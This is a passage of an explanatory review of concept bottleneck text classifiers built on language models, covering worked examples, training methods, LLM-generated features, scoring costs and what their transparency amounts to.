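# Bottleneck classifiers built on language models: whether deciding from a few named features makes them more transparent

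## What a bottleneck classifier is

A bottleneck classifier sorts texts into categories in two steps. It first scores a text on a short list of features with plain names, such as "creates time pressure", and then computes the category from those scores alone. The set of features is called the bottleneck because the text can affect the category only through these scores. Most papers call the features "concepts" and the whole design a "concept bottleneck model". "Cognitive bottleneck" is a rarer label for the same idea.

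The more common design is the end-to-end model. Training adjusts a single neural network until it maps texts to mostly correct categories, with no named step in between. Many spam filters and detectors of abusive comments work this way. Raschka (2026), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, expects a classifier built for one narrow, well-defined problem to be competitive with a newer general-purpose one on accuracy, speed and cost. But people cannot tell from high accuracy what the network bases a decision on. The network turns the text into hidden states, which are long rows of numbers, before it assigns a category. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) point out in *Gated Concept Adapters* that the individual numbers do not correspond to any stable piece of evidence that a person could name. A detector of toxic comments can therefore do well on average while treating the mere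 mention of an identity group as a sign of toxicity.

### Scores, weights and interventions

The feature extractor, g, turns a text x into a row of numerical scores c = g(x), one for each feature. The final predictor, f, turns those scores into a category y = f(c), so the whole classifier is y = f(g(x)). In the classifiers discussed here, g contains a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and is as large and opaque as any other network. The final predictor is usually a linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias.

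Take an invented fraud filter with three features. An email scores 0.9 on "time pressure", 0.8 on "asks for a password" and 0.1 on "refers to an earlier conversation". The weights are 2, 3 and −2.5, and the bias is −2. (The weight for an earlier conversation is negative because a stranger seldom has one to refer to.) The sum is

2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 − 2.5 × 0.1 − 2 = 1.95

This sum, called the logit, can be any real number. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns it into a fraud probability of about 0.88. Anyone can see where the result came from. The password request added 2.4 to the logit, the time pressure added 1.8, and the faint trace of an earlier conversation subtracted 0.25.

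Suppose a person opens the email and finds that it only warns its readers never to give out a password. She sets the score for "asks for a password" to 0 and recomputes. The logit falls to −0.45 and the probability to about 0.39, so the classifier no longer labels the email as fraud. Changing a score by hand and recomputing the decision is called an intervention, and an intervention that sets a feature to zero is called an ablation. If the email did ask for a password but belonged to a long-running exchange, she could instead raise "refers to an earlier conversation" from 0.1 to 1, which would give a logit of −0.3 and a probability of about 0.43. Neither change requires retraining.

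An intervention changes a number inside the model but nothing in the outside world. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the name, illustrates this with a swollen knee. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, in which case reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. A model can still use swelling as evidence, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve its prediction.

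All of this works only if the category is predicted from the features alone. Koh and colleagues compare two similar-looking designs that don't meet this condition. One network predicts the features and the category separately from the same input, so editing a feature score doesn't change the category. The other gives the final predictor both the feature scores and the input itself. Editing a score then has some effect, but the direct path from the input, called a side channel, may still carry information about the password request after someone has set its score to zero.

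Without a side channel, two emails with identical scores always get the same category, however differently they read. The design also assumes that the features capture everything in an email that bears on fraud, which may not be true. According to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on bottleneck models, information missing from an incomplete list of features is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or ends up in the scores of features that are supposed to mean something else, which is called leakage.

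### Soft and hard scores

The fraud filter uses soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Hard scores are either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), so the prediction depends on the input only through the presence or absence of each feature, as *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says of images. Rounding the example email's scores gives 1, 1 and 0, which changes the logit from 1.95 to 3.

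With three hard features there are only eight possible combinations, and the whole behaviour of the final predictor fits on a few lines:

| Time pressure | Asks for a password | Earlier conversation | Logit | Fraud probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −2 | 0.12 |
| yes | no | no | 0 | 0.50 |
| no | yes | no | 1 | 0.73 |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | 0.95 |
| no | no | yes | −4.5 | 0.01 |
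| yes | no | yes | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| no | yes | yes | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The seventh line gives a fraud probability of only 0.18 to an email that asks for a password without urgency and refers to an earlier conversation. Whoever runs the filter might object, because a thief who has taken over a colleague's account would write exactly that email. They can find this weakness by reading the line, before any such email arrives.

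Each added feature doubles the number of lines in the table. Six features make 64 lines, ten make 1,024, and the 112 features that Koh and colleagues used for birds make more than 10^33. With more than a dozen or so features, a reader has to rely on the weights instead. Still, the number of cases to check grows with the number of features rather than the size of the raw input. This is a large part of the theoretical case for bottlenecks in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025).

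Hard scores lose information about degree, since 0.51 and 0.99 both become "present". Most of the models that Knab and colleagues surveyed keep soft scores, although these allow more leakage. The survey also finds that a zero is ambiguous, because it can mean weak evidence, a definite no, or "unknown". In the fraud filter, a zero on "asks for a password" might mean that the email contains no such request, or that the request is in an attached picture that the extractor cannot process. The same ambiguity applies when an ablation sets a score to zero.

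Designs also differ in what happens to the remaining scores after a correction. In the fraud filter, they stay the same. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* fixes the corrected feature at its true value and resamples the others given that value, so one correction can change several correlated scores.

### Training the two parts

In the classical form, each training input is labelled with its true category and a human judgement on every feature. For the fraud filter, someone would have to mark each email for time pressure, password requests and earlier conversations. Koh and colleagues describe three ways to use such data.

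In independent training, the extractor learns to predict the human feature labels from the text, and the final predictor learns to predict the category from those same labels. The predictor receives the extractor's own scores, errors included, only when the classifier is in use.

Sequential training starts with the same extractor but fits the final predictor to the extractor's scores. If the extractor regularly overrates time pressure in newsletters, the predictor can compensate by giving that feature a smaller weight.

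In joint training both parts learn at once, by minimising a single quantity:

category loss + λ × feature loss

Each loss measures how far the model's output is from the labels, and λ is a positive number that the developer picks. A large λ keeps the scores close to the human labels, so the result is similar to that of sequential training. As λ shrinks towards zero, the feature labels lose their influence and the model approaches an end-to-end model with a narrow layer in the middle.

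Koh and colleagues compared the three training methods on two image tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to tell 200 bird species apart by 112 features such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 grades for sequential and joint training, 0.435 for independent training and 0.441 for an end-to-end model. On the birds, the end-to-end model had the lowest error rate, at 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for sequential and independent training.

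They then simulated an expert who corrects the scores. Replacing two of the ten x-ray features with their true values lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained model did best, although it had been the weakest of the three without corrections, presumably because its final predictor had learned from true feature values, which are what a correction supplies. With joint training on the x-rays at a λ of only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the scores no longer matched the features they were named after very well.

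These corrections came from stored labels, so no radiologist or birdwatcher took part. For the birds, every member of a species shared one set of feature labels, which Koh and colleagues acknowledge makes the results optimistic. When they replaced the small three-layer network that served as the x-ray model's final predictor with a linear layer, accuracy before any correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They could not explain this difference, which remains relevant because linear layers are the standard choice in later work.

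Knab and colleagues find no dominant training regime in the literature. Independent training is good for corrections, but it may need expensive human feature labels for both parts. It is workable when the feature list is short. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, trained a real fraud filter this way with six features: "problem alert", "time pressure", "attachment interaction", "update notification", "operational tone" and "reply request". A frozen neural network turns the email into numbers, a small separate classifier for each feature decides whether it is present, and a logistic regression (the same kind of formula as in the invented filter) gives the verdict. They fitted the regression on 366 phishing and 185 legitimate emails, and the filter classified 92.3% of its test emails correctly.

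### From images to text

The idea predates its name, and Koh and colleagues trace it to two systems from 2009, one for recognising faces and one for identifying animals. End-to-end networks soon overtook both in accuracy. Koh and colleagues contributed a simple way to convert a modern network by resizing one layer to have one unit per feature and adding a loss that ties each unit to its feature. The research that followed still deals mostly with images. More than 80% of the papers in the survey by Knab and colleagues use images only, and their catalogue lists just five models that work on text alone.

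The classical method is hard to apply to text because there is no agreed list of features that make a comment toxic or a review favourable, as there is for identifying birds or reading medical scans. Ranjbar and colleagues note that the relevant evidence in text varies with the task and the context and is hard to list in advance. Developers got round this mostly by using language models, which can propose features and score texts on them without human labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) built the bottleneck into the language model itself, for generating text as well as classifying it.

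In language work, an alternative to bottlenecks is rationale extraction, which Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe as highlighting the words in the input that justify a prediction. For the fraud filter, it might mark "within 24 hours", where a bottleneck would report a high score for time pressure. Bailleux and colleagues find that highlighted words do not provide a general reason, and that a feature score does not show which words produced it.

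### Three meanings of "transparent"

People who call a bottleneck classifier transparent may mean that its decisions can be inspected, that a user can correct them, or that people who work with it come to rely on it appropriately. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another.

The claim that people can inspect the classifier follows most directly from its structure. Given the scores and the weights, anyone can retrace the fraud filter's sum and, when the verdict is wrong, tell a wrong score from a badly chosen weight. But this covers only the second half of the classifier. The sum shows that the password request added 2.4 to the logit, but not why the extractor gave the email 0.8 on that feature, which is as obscure as anything in an end-to-end model. Inspection also depends on the user. Barbiero and colleagues define a model as interpretable to a given user, to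 a greater or lesser degree, if that user reaches the same results as the model from the same inputs. A security analyst may pass that test with a list of features that a new employee could not apply reliably.

For correction, a person must also be able to improve the decision by changing a score. This can fail even when every score is named and visible, as it did in the x-ray model with the small λ.

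Appropriate reliance means that people follow the filter when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A neat list of reasons could conceivably lead them to accept its decisions in both cases. Bogani and colleagues write that inspection and correction "are assumed to foster appropriate reliance", and they ran experiments with several hundred participants because so few studies had tested that assumption.

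## Features scored by prompting a language model

In the classical method, people list the features and score the training texts. A large language model can do both when given a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary language. For the fraud filter, a developer might show the model a few dozen labelled emails, and it might suggest "asks for a password" as a feature. She would then give it each email separately and ask whether the sender asks for a password. A small final predictor uses the answers as scores to make its decision.

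Asking the language model directly whether the email is fraud would be simpler and would take one query instead of one per feature. But the developer would then have no feature scores to check and no weights to change.

### Text Bottleneck Models

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Text Bottleneck Model in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. Later researchers have often used the model for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4 proposes the model's features and scores texts on them.

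Each feature is a short record with a name, a description, a question about the text, the permitted answers, guidance on when each answer applies, and a number for each answer. One sample record in the prompt concerns email scams. Its feature is "extremely generous offer", and its question is what type of offer the text describes. An extremely generous offer counts as 1, no offer as −1, an ordinary offer as −2 and an uncertain case as 0. Most features have a simpler scale of +1, −1 and 0. The numbers settle part of the decision before training, because a linear layer has only one weight for each feature. Whatever that weight is, an ordinary offer moves the logit twice as far from the uncertain case as no offer does.

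The feature list starts empty and grows over 30 rounds. Suppose a classifier predicts the star ratings of restaurant reviews and so far has two features, atmosphere and food quality. One reviewer praises the food and the ambiance, complains about the limited menu and gives three stars. Another praises the food, the atmosphere and the choice of dishes, and gives five. Both reviews score +1 on each feature, so the classifier has to predict the same rating for them. If these were the only two reviews, its best guess would be four stars, which is one star off for each.

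The program searches for such cases. For every training text, it finds the ten texts with the most similar scores and measures how far off the current predictions for this group are. The 20 texts with the worst groups go into a prompt with their correct labels, a description of the task and the existing feature list. GPT-4 then proposes a feature that might tell them apart, in this case "menu variety":

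| Review | Atmosphere | Food quality | Menu variety | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food and ambiance, limited menu | +1 | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Good food, atmosphere and choice | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 |

Four stars plus the menu score now gives the right rating for both.

A second prompt fixes proposals with ambiguous questions or broken formatting. GPT-4 scores the training texts on the new feature, and the program refits the linear layer. The program keeps the feature if predictions for a random sample of 100 training texts improve by more than a set margin. Otherwise it drops the feature and starts the next round.

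To score a text, GPT-4 receives the text and one feature record. It picks out relevant passages, reasons about them and chooses one of the permitted answers. For a review that scored +1 on menu variety, it quoted "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed". Such quotations partly address the complaint that a feature score doesn't show which words produced it. But GPT-4 also generates the quotation, and its answer may not have depended on those words. A score of zero can mean "uncertain" or "not applicable", and the program also records a zero when it can't read GPT-4's reply.

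Because the features are added one at a time, a developer can see what each contributes. On Yelp reviews, adding "customer recommendation" lowered the error a lot, while "mention of overpricing" made hardly any difference. In another task, the classifier had to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, and its feature list came to include "hypothesis truthfulness", which concerns only the second sentence. Researchers already knew that this dataset allows such shortcuts, but here anyone could find the shortcut by reading the feature list.

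The procedure tests each candidate feature on the training texts, so a feature can be admitted for fitting quirks of those texts. Ludan and colleagues normally trained on 250 texts. When they used only 50 restaurant reviews, performance on new reviews peaked at about five features and then fell, as overly specific features such as "menu misrepresentation" entered the list. Results also vary between runs. Five runs with 250 reviews found mostly the same main features, but their mean squared errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.48. The two best runs had features that come close to restating the star rating, such as "overall restaurant quality". This fault, called label entanglement, improves the predictions but does very little to explain them.

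### Adjectives for hate speech and counter speech

Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, had social scientists choose the features. Their Speech Concept Bottleneck Model recognises hate speech and counter speech (replies that oppose hate with facts, warnings or appeals to empathy). Its features are all adjectives, such as "hostile", "sexist" and "conciliatory", which the social scientists collected from earlier research and then added to. The list is fixed, so the method does not search for features, and most of its novelty is in the scoring.

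A language model generates text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece. Programs usually draw one at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "yes" on one occasion and "no" on the next. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues instead calculate a score directly from the probabilities, so it is the same every time. They give the model the prompt "Tell me if the adjective [adjective] describes the content of the following text", followed by the comment, and add up the probabilities of all the ways a reply could begin with "yes". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "yes" has a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.70. This requires access to the probabilities, so they used two openly available models from Meta, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

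A score of 0.70 for "hostile" measures how likely the model is to answer that the comment is hostile, not how hostile the comment is. An unmistakable but mild insult could score higher than a vicious one in unfamiliar slang. The sum also misses affirmative replies that begin with some other word, such as "Certainly".

Some changes to the prompt affect the scores more than others. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tried assigning the model eight different roles, including psychologist, linguist and content moderator, as well as no role. The resulting scores correlated at about 0.9 on average. Adding a definition of the adjective to the prompt changed the scores more, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at only 0.63 on one dataset and 0.59 on another. Without the definition, the scores apparently reflect a somewhat different meaning of the adjective.

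The final predictor isn't linear. It begins with a "relevance gate", which multiplies each score by a number between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid(W · v) × v

Here v is the row of adjective scores, W is a learned table of weights, sigmoid is the logistic function, and the multiplication by v is entry by entry. Each multiplier depends on all the scores, so "sarcastic" can have a high multiplier in one comment and a low one in another. A small neural network then computes the category from the gated scores z. An extra term in the training loss penalises adjectives that are relevant to several categories, which makes the explanations shorter.

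The gate and the small network together have about 76,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 278 million in a common end-to-end model. Even 76,000 is far too many for anyone to retrace a decision as they could in the fraud filter. The explanations list the adjectives with the highest gated scores. But these scores are inputs to the small network, so a high score doesn't show whether the adjective pushed the decision towards hate speech or away from it.

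Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also had GPT-4o write a list of 321 adjectives. It included only 24% of the experts' adjectives, even counting synonyms, yet the classifier worked almost as well. This is convenient for anyone who needs a classifier in a new field and has no experts available. But it somewhat weakens the case for transparency, because if two lists with so little in common work about equally well, neither can be treated as the definitive set of reasons why a comment is hateful. At most, a list shows the reasons one particular classifier relies on.

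### Searching for a better list

A Text Bottleneck Model never removes a feature once it has added it, and GPT-4 proposes each new one from only about 20 texts. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024; published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025), Feng, Kothari and colleagues argue that proposals based on so few texts are far from optimal. Their method fixes the number of features, usually at ten or fewer, and keeps replacing them.

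One of their tasks was to predict from clinical notes whether a patient would have to return to hospital. A language model first extracts key phrases from every note, such as "chronic kidney disease". The key phrases are short enough to summarise hundreds of notes in one prompt. From the most predictive phrases the model writes an initial list of yes/no questions, which are the features. The search then repeats these steps:

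1. The program drops one question from the list and picks a random half of the notes.
2. On that half, it fits a regression to find the key phrases that help to predict the outcome beyond what the remaining questions already contribute.
3. The language model reads these phrases in order of importance and proposes ten replacement questions. "Chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury" might lead to "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
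4. The language model answers all ten questions for every note, with one query per note.
5. The program uses the other half of the notes to decide whether a new question replaces the old one.

For a single candidate, the rule in the last step is

probability of replacement = min(1, P(new) / P(old))

P(new) is the probability that the classifier with the new question, fitted on the first half, assigns to the actual outcomes in the second half. P(old) is the same probability with the old question. The program always accepts a new question that makes the outcomes more probable. If the new question makes them half as probable, the program accepts it half the time, so the search can move on from a list that no single replacement would improve. With ten candidates, the program first draws one, favouring those that predict well, and then applies a longer version of the rule.

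The approach is Bayesian in that it starts from a prior, here the language model's general knowledge of what might predict the outcome, and revises it using data. Feng and colleagues split the notes so that the language model proposes questions using only some of the outcomes. Without any outcomes, it would propose many irrelevant questions, and the program would waste time rejecting them. With all the outcomes, its proposals would already reflect all the evidence, so the formula would accept every one, and no data would be left for catching the model's mistakes.

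The program keeps up to 20 of the last lists of questions from its search and averages their predictions. The share of lists that include a question indicates how sure one can be that it belongs there. In the hospital task, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists and "substance dependence" in 6%. Because of this averaging, someone retracing a prediction has to go through up to 20 short sums instead of one.

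Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the search settles on the best-predicting lists as the number of texts grows, even if the language model's initial guesses are poor. They also tested it on hospital notes with artificial outcomes computed from five questions about alcohol, smoking, drugs, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, the search predicted the outcomes as well as a classifier given those five questions from the start. It kept several versions of the smoking question because the data were not enough to distinguish them.

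This was a favourable test, because the outcomes followed from a weighted sum of a few yes/no answers, which is the form the search assumes. Nobody knows whether such a list of questions exists for toxic comments. The proof also concerns only how well a list predicts, and a question that merely restates the category would predict very well.

### Contrasting pairs and a second model

In the Text Bottleneck Model and in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, the same model writes a feature and scores texts on it, so a vague feature such as "subtle irony" can mean whatever that model interprets it to mean. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, use different models for the two steps. In their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery, xAI's Grok 4 proposes features, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scores texts on them, and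 a DeepSeek model scores the same texts again.

Grok proposes the first few features by comparing random groups of texts from two categories. It then receives pairs of similar texts from opposite categories. For the fraud filter, a pair might be a genuine notice about an expiring password and a forged one. Since both are about passwords, the model can't use the topic to tell them apart and has to find a smaller difference, such as a link that doesn't match the sender's address. The program chooses moderately similar pairs, because near-duplicates tend to differ only in trivial details, while very different texts have too little in common for the comparison to be informative.

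Some of the resulting features are patterns that ordinary software can find, such as "contains a final game score". Each of these comes with a regular expression, which describes a sequence of characters such as two numbers with a dash between them. Other features require reading comprehension, such as "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". For these, Grok has to write step-by-step instructions, because Wang and colleagues rule out broad questions such as whether a text is aggressive.

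The DeepSeek model applies each definition without seeing the scores from GPT-4o mini. If the two sets of scores agree too little, the program discards the feature. Pattern-matching features pass automatically, since the software returns the same result every time, so the check only does any work on the reading-comprehension features. (Wang and colleagues also had people apply the definitions, which bears on whether features mean what their names say.)

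A surviving feature must also improve predictions for held-out texts beyond what the features already on the list achieve. This limits label entanglement but doesn't rule it out. In a classifier for sports news, "mentions an athlete or a team" could be admitted once, but a second feature of the same kind would add nothing. Wang and colleagues also define a cap on a feature's correlation with the category. They switched it off in their experiments to see whether the pairs and the selection rule would be enough without it, and no admitted feature had a correlation above 0.59.

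The lists are longer as a result, with a median of 21.5 features over ten tasks, compared with 6 for Text Bottleneck Models, which are about as accurate. The default classifier for measuring each feature's gain is LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because they expect an auditor to examine the features. But using LightGBM means giving up the short weighted sum, which was the easiest part of the fraud filter to inspect.

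### The cost of asking about every feature

If every feature needs its own query for every text, the number of queries is the number of texts times the number of features. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* gives the figures for DBpedia, a dataset with 560,000 training texts, for which ChatGPT had proposed 476 features:

560,000 × 476 = 266,560,000 queries

Scoring 1,000 texts with Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, took 8.8 hours. At that rate, the whole dataset would take about 205 days.

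These classifiers also have to query the language model after training. A Text Bottleneck Model with 30 features needs 30 queries for each new text, so a filter that handles a million emails a day would need 30 million queries a day. The Speech Concept Bottleneck Model likewise needs one query per adjective for each text. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues reduce the computation per query by processing the unchanging start of the prompt only once, but the number of queries stays the same.

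One remedy is to put several questions into the same query. Feng and colleagues typically use about five features and go through the list five times, for a total of 25 replacement steps. On 560,000 texts, that would take roughly 14 million queries, each covering ten candidate questions. They note that a model can reliably answer only a limited number of questions at once. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (October 2026) also combines questions. The language model fills in a whole list of yes/no features for each text, logistic regression uses them to classify it, and the list improves over several rounds. Every new text still needs a query, even when the questions are combined.

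Wang and colleagues propose using the language model only at design time. For example, the model might suggest the phrase "within 24 hours" as a sign of fraud and write a regular expression for it. A mail server can then check any number of emails for the phrase without contacting a language model. The design stage takes three to ten hours and costs $5 to $15 for 1,000 texts, compared with $1 to $2 for a Text Bottleneck Model, but the developer runs it only once.

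This holds only for the pattern-matching features, though Wang and colleagues present it as a property of their whole method. A person or a model still has to read each new text to decide whether it "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative", and GPT-4o mini did this in their experiments. They acknowledge that fixed patterns are also easier to evade. A fraudster who learns about the rule can write "by tomorrow evening" instead.

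Long Wang (2026), in *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces*, tried another way to avoid scoring each text at the time of use. In a small study of customer-service dialogues, a language model scored training dialogues on ten named features, from 0 to 4. The program learned from these scores what a good reply should emphasise and condensed the result into seven plain-language rules. The model that writes the replies receives these rules together with the raw dialogue. Skipping the scoring step in this way also removes the bottleneck, because nothing forces the model to base its reply on the named features alone.

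Features can also be scored by their similarity to a text, which takes less computation than prompting a language model. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, classify texts this way and cite the high cost of running language models as one reason. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* uses similarity to produce training scores. A small model turns each text and each feature name into a row of numbers, and the score is the sum of the products of the two rows' matching entries. For DBpedia, the small model has to run 560,000 + 476 times instead of 560,000 × 476 times, and the scoring took about 1.6 hours. However, a text can be similar to a feature name without having the feature. For example, an email warning readers never to give out a password is very close in meaning to "asks for a password".

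## Bottleneck layers built into the network

A developer can avoid querying a language model about every new text by having the classifier's own network compute the feature scores. The backbone is usually a fairly small pretrained model, such as BERT or RoBERTa. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new hidden state for every token. In the standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa, a hidden state is a row of 768 numbers. An ordinary classifier computes the category from the last layer's hidden states. The simplest bottleneck design adds a layer that turns those hidden states into one score per feature, and the final predictor receives only the scores.

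A large language model may still help during training, by proposing features or labelling texts, but the classifier runs without it afterwards. One pass through the network produces all the scores, whether there are six features or several hundred.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, were among the first to build a bottleneck layer for text. They added a new layer rather than resizing an existing one, as Koh and colleagues had done with image networks, because they expected that cutting hundreds of units down to a handful would damage the backbone's representation of the text. Their features can be positive, negative or unknown. In a restaurant review, "food" is positive if the reviewer liked the food and unknown if the review doesn't mention it.

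Their method, C3M, starts from a small set of texts that people have labelled for a few features. For film reviews these are acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography. ChatGPT proposes further features, such as "soundtrack", and fills in the missing labels. Some of its labels are wrong, so the program trains the network on blends of two texts:

blend = λ × text A + (1 − λ) × text B

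Here λ is a random number between 0.5 and 1, and the formula applies to the hidden states, the feature labels and the category. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the label for "food" is 1 in text A and 0 in text B. The network is then trained to give the blend a "food" score of 0.8, so a mistake in either label affects training less than it would if that text were used alone.

On restaurant reviews, which had plenty of human labels, simply adding ChatGPT's labels lowered the accuracy of the feature scores from 96% to 91% with RoBERTa as the backbone. Blending them instead brought it back to 96%. Tan and colleagues also compared independent, sequential and joint training. On text, joint training gave the most accurate categories and the feature scores closest to the labels. They think this is because the backbone can adapt to both tasks at once, whereas in the other two methods it stops changing once it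 has learned the feature labels.

### From similarity scores to a trained layer

C3M still needs people to label some of the texts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* removes the need for these labels and builds its classifier, called a CB-LLM, in five steps.

**Step 1: generating the features.** ChatGPT receives one prompt for each category. The prompt contains four hand-written features as examples and a request for more. For negative film reviews, the examples include "lack of emotional impact" and "uninteresting cinematography". The complete feature list combines the answers for all the categories:

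| Dataset | Categories | New features requested per category | Features in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 100 | 208 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 2 | 100 | 248 |
| AG News (news stories by topic) | 4 | 50 | 216 |
| DBpedia (encyclopaedia entries by type) | 14 | 30 | 476 |

With the four examples included, each category should have 104, 54 or 34 features. This accounts for every total except Yelp's, which is 40 higher than expected.

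**Step 2: scoring the training texts.** The developers score each text x by its similarity to the name of each feature c_j, using a small model E in place of a large language model:

S_j(x) = E(c_j) · E(x)

These scores only serve as training targets, so E has no role once the classifier is finished.

**Step 3: correcting the scores.** Similarity scores can be wrong, as with the email that warns its readers never to give out a password. The developers remove some of these errors with the help of the correct category, which is known for every training text. Each feature belongs to the category whose prompt produced it. The corrected score is

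S_j(x), if S_j(x) is positive and feature j belongs to the category of x

0, otherwise

In a fraud filter built this way, "asks for a password" would belong to the category "fraud". The harmless warning is labelled "legitimate", so its score on that feature would correctly become 0.

But the rule doesn't check whether a feature is really present. Take an invented five-star review that praises the lobster and complains about the price:

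| Feature | Category of the feature | Similarity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicious food" | positive | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "Great value for the price" | positive | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "Overpriced" | negative | 0.48 | 0 |
| "Unprofessional service" | negative | −0.04 | 0 |

The correction deletes "overpriced", which is true of the review, and keeps "great value for the price", which is false. It moves the scores towards the category, which only sometimes makes them more accurate. The correction requires almost no extra resources and raised test accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but it also puts the category into the training targets, which creates an obvious risk of label entanglement.

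**Step 4: training the layer.** The new layer receives the backbone's representation of a text and produces a row A(x) with one number per feature. Training adjusts both the backbone and the new layer to maximise the average of

Sim(A(x), corrected scores of x)

over all training texts. Sim is a version of cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two rows and ignores their overall size. If the corrected scores are 0.6 and 0.2, the outputs 6 and 2 match them perfectly. A feature score in a CB-LLM is therefore not a probability, and it has no fixed scale. This version also cubes the entries before comparing them. That turns a ratio of 3 to 1 into 27 to 1, so the layer learns mainly which features stand out most.

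Step 3 can't be repeated when the classifier is in use, because nobody knows the category of a new text. The trained layer has to produce scores that resemble corrected ones without that step. To do this well, it has to infer something about the category while it is still computing the features.

**Step 5: fitting the final predictor.** The program first replaces negative outputs with zero, because a negative score on "great humour" could mean either that a film has no jokes or that its jokes are bad. It then fits a linear layer to the remaining scores by minimising

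category loss + λ × (α × sum of |w| + (1 − α)/2 × sum of w²)

where w stands for each weight in turn, λ is 0.0007 and α is 0.99. The first sum pushes many weights to exactly zero, and with α this close to 1 it makes up nearly all of the penalty. This matters for anyone who wants to read the weights. With 476 features and 14 categories, the DBpedia classifier could have up to 6,664 of them.

The result can be read like the fraud filter, since each feature contributes its score times its weight. Once the 560,000 Yelp reviews had been scored, training took about 9 hours, the same as fine-tuning an ordinary classifier on them.

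A list of this length is not enough for generating text, where the model has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The CB-LLM for text generation therefore has unnamed units alongside the named features, and these units amount to a side channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead increases the number of features to over a hundred thousand.

### Reading features from several layers

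In a CB-LLM, all the features sit at the end of the backbone, and their names are fixed before training. Ranjbar and colleagues changed both in their Gated Concept Adapters. An adapter is a small trainable module added to a pretrained network. Here, several of the backbone's layers each get an adapter that computes feature scores from that layer's hidden states. Training uses category labels, but no list of features or feature labels.

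For a text classifier, the computation has five stages.

1. *Readout.* The adapter compresses the hidden state h of each token into a much shorter row z, replaces negative entries with zero, and expands the result into feature scores c:

   z = max(0, W₁h + b₁), c = W₂z + b₂

   The compression makes it harder for the adapter to simply copy the hidden state.

2. *Gating.* Every score is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on all the scores for that token:

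   gated c = sigmoid((W₃c + b₃)/τ) × c

The constant τ controls how sharp the gates are, and a small τ brings them close to 0 or 1. The gates resemble the relevance gate in the Speech Concept Bottleneck Model, but they work on single tokens, so a feature can be switched off for one word and stay on for the next.

3. *Pooling.* The adapter takes a weighted average over all tokens, which leaves one score per feature for the whole text. The weights depend on the gated scores, so some tokens count for more than others.

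4. *Attention over layers.* For each category, a small network gives every adapter a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The scores from the different layers are then averaged using these weights. "Insult" and "threat" can thus draw on different layers for the same comment.

5. *Prediction.* A linear layer turns the averaged scores into a logit for each category.

The contribution of one feature at one layer is

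layer weight × feature score × final weight

Suppose a toxicity classifier has one adapter at an early layer and one at a late layer. For the category "insult", the layer weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The fifth feature scores 2 at the early layer and 1 at the late one, and its final weight is 1.5. The feature adds 0.7 × 2 × 1.5 = 2.1 to the "insult" logit through the early layer and 0.3 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.45 through the late one.

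The layer weights depend on the feature scores, so setting the early score to zero may also change those weights and shift the logit by more or less than 2.1. Ranjbar and colleagues therefore recompute the layer weights and the prediction after every change. Also, the fifth feature of the early layer and the fifth of the late layer share the final weight of 1.5, even though they come from separate adapters and may represent quite different things.

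The layer weights also need careful interpretation, because the layer at which evidence for an emotion appears depends partly on how the classifier was trained. When Ranjbar and colleagues trained the backbone and adapters of a 28-label emotion classifier together, evidence for the emotions came from early, middle and late layers. When they instead attached adapters to a frozen backbone already trained on the task, the late layers dominated.

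### Keeping the features apart and naming them

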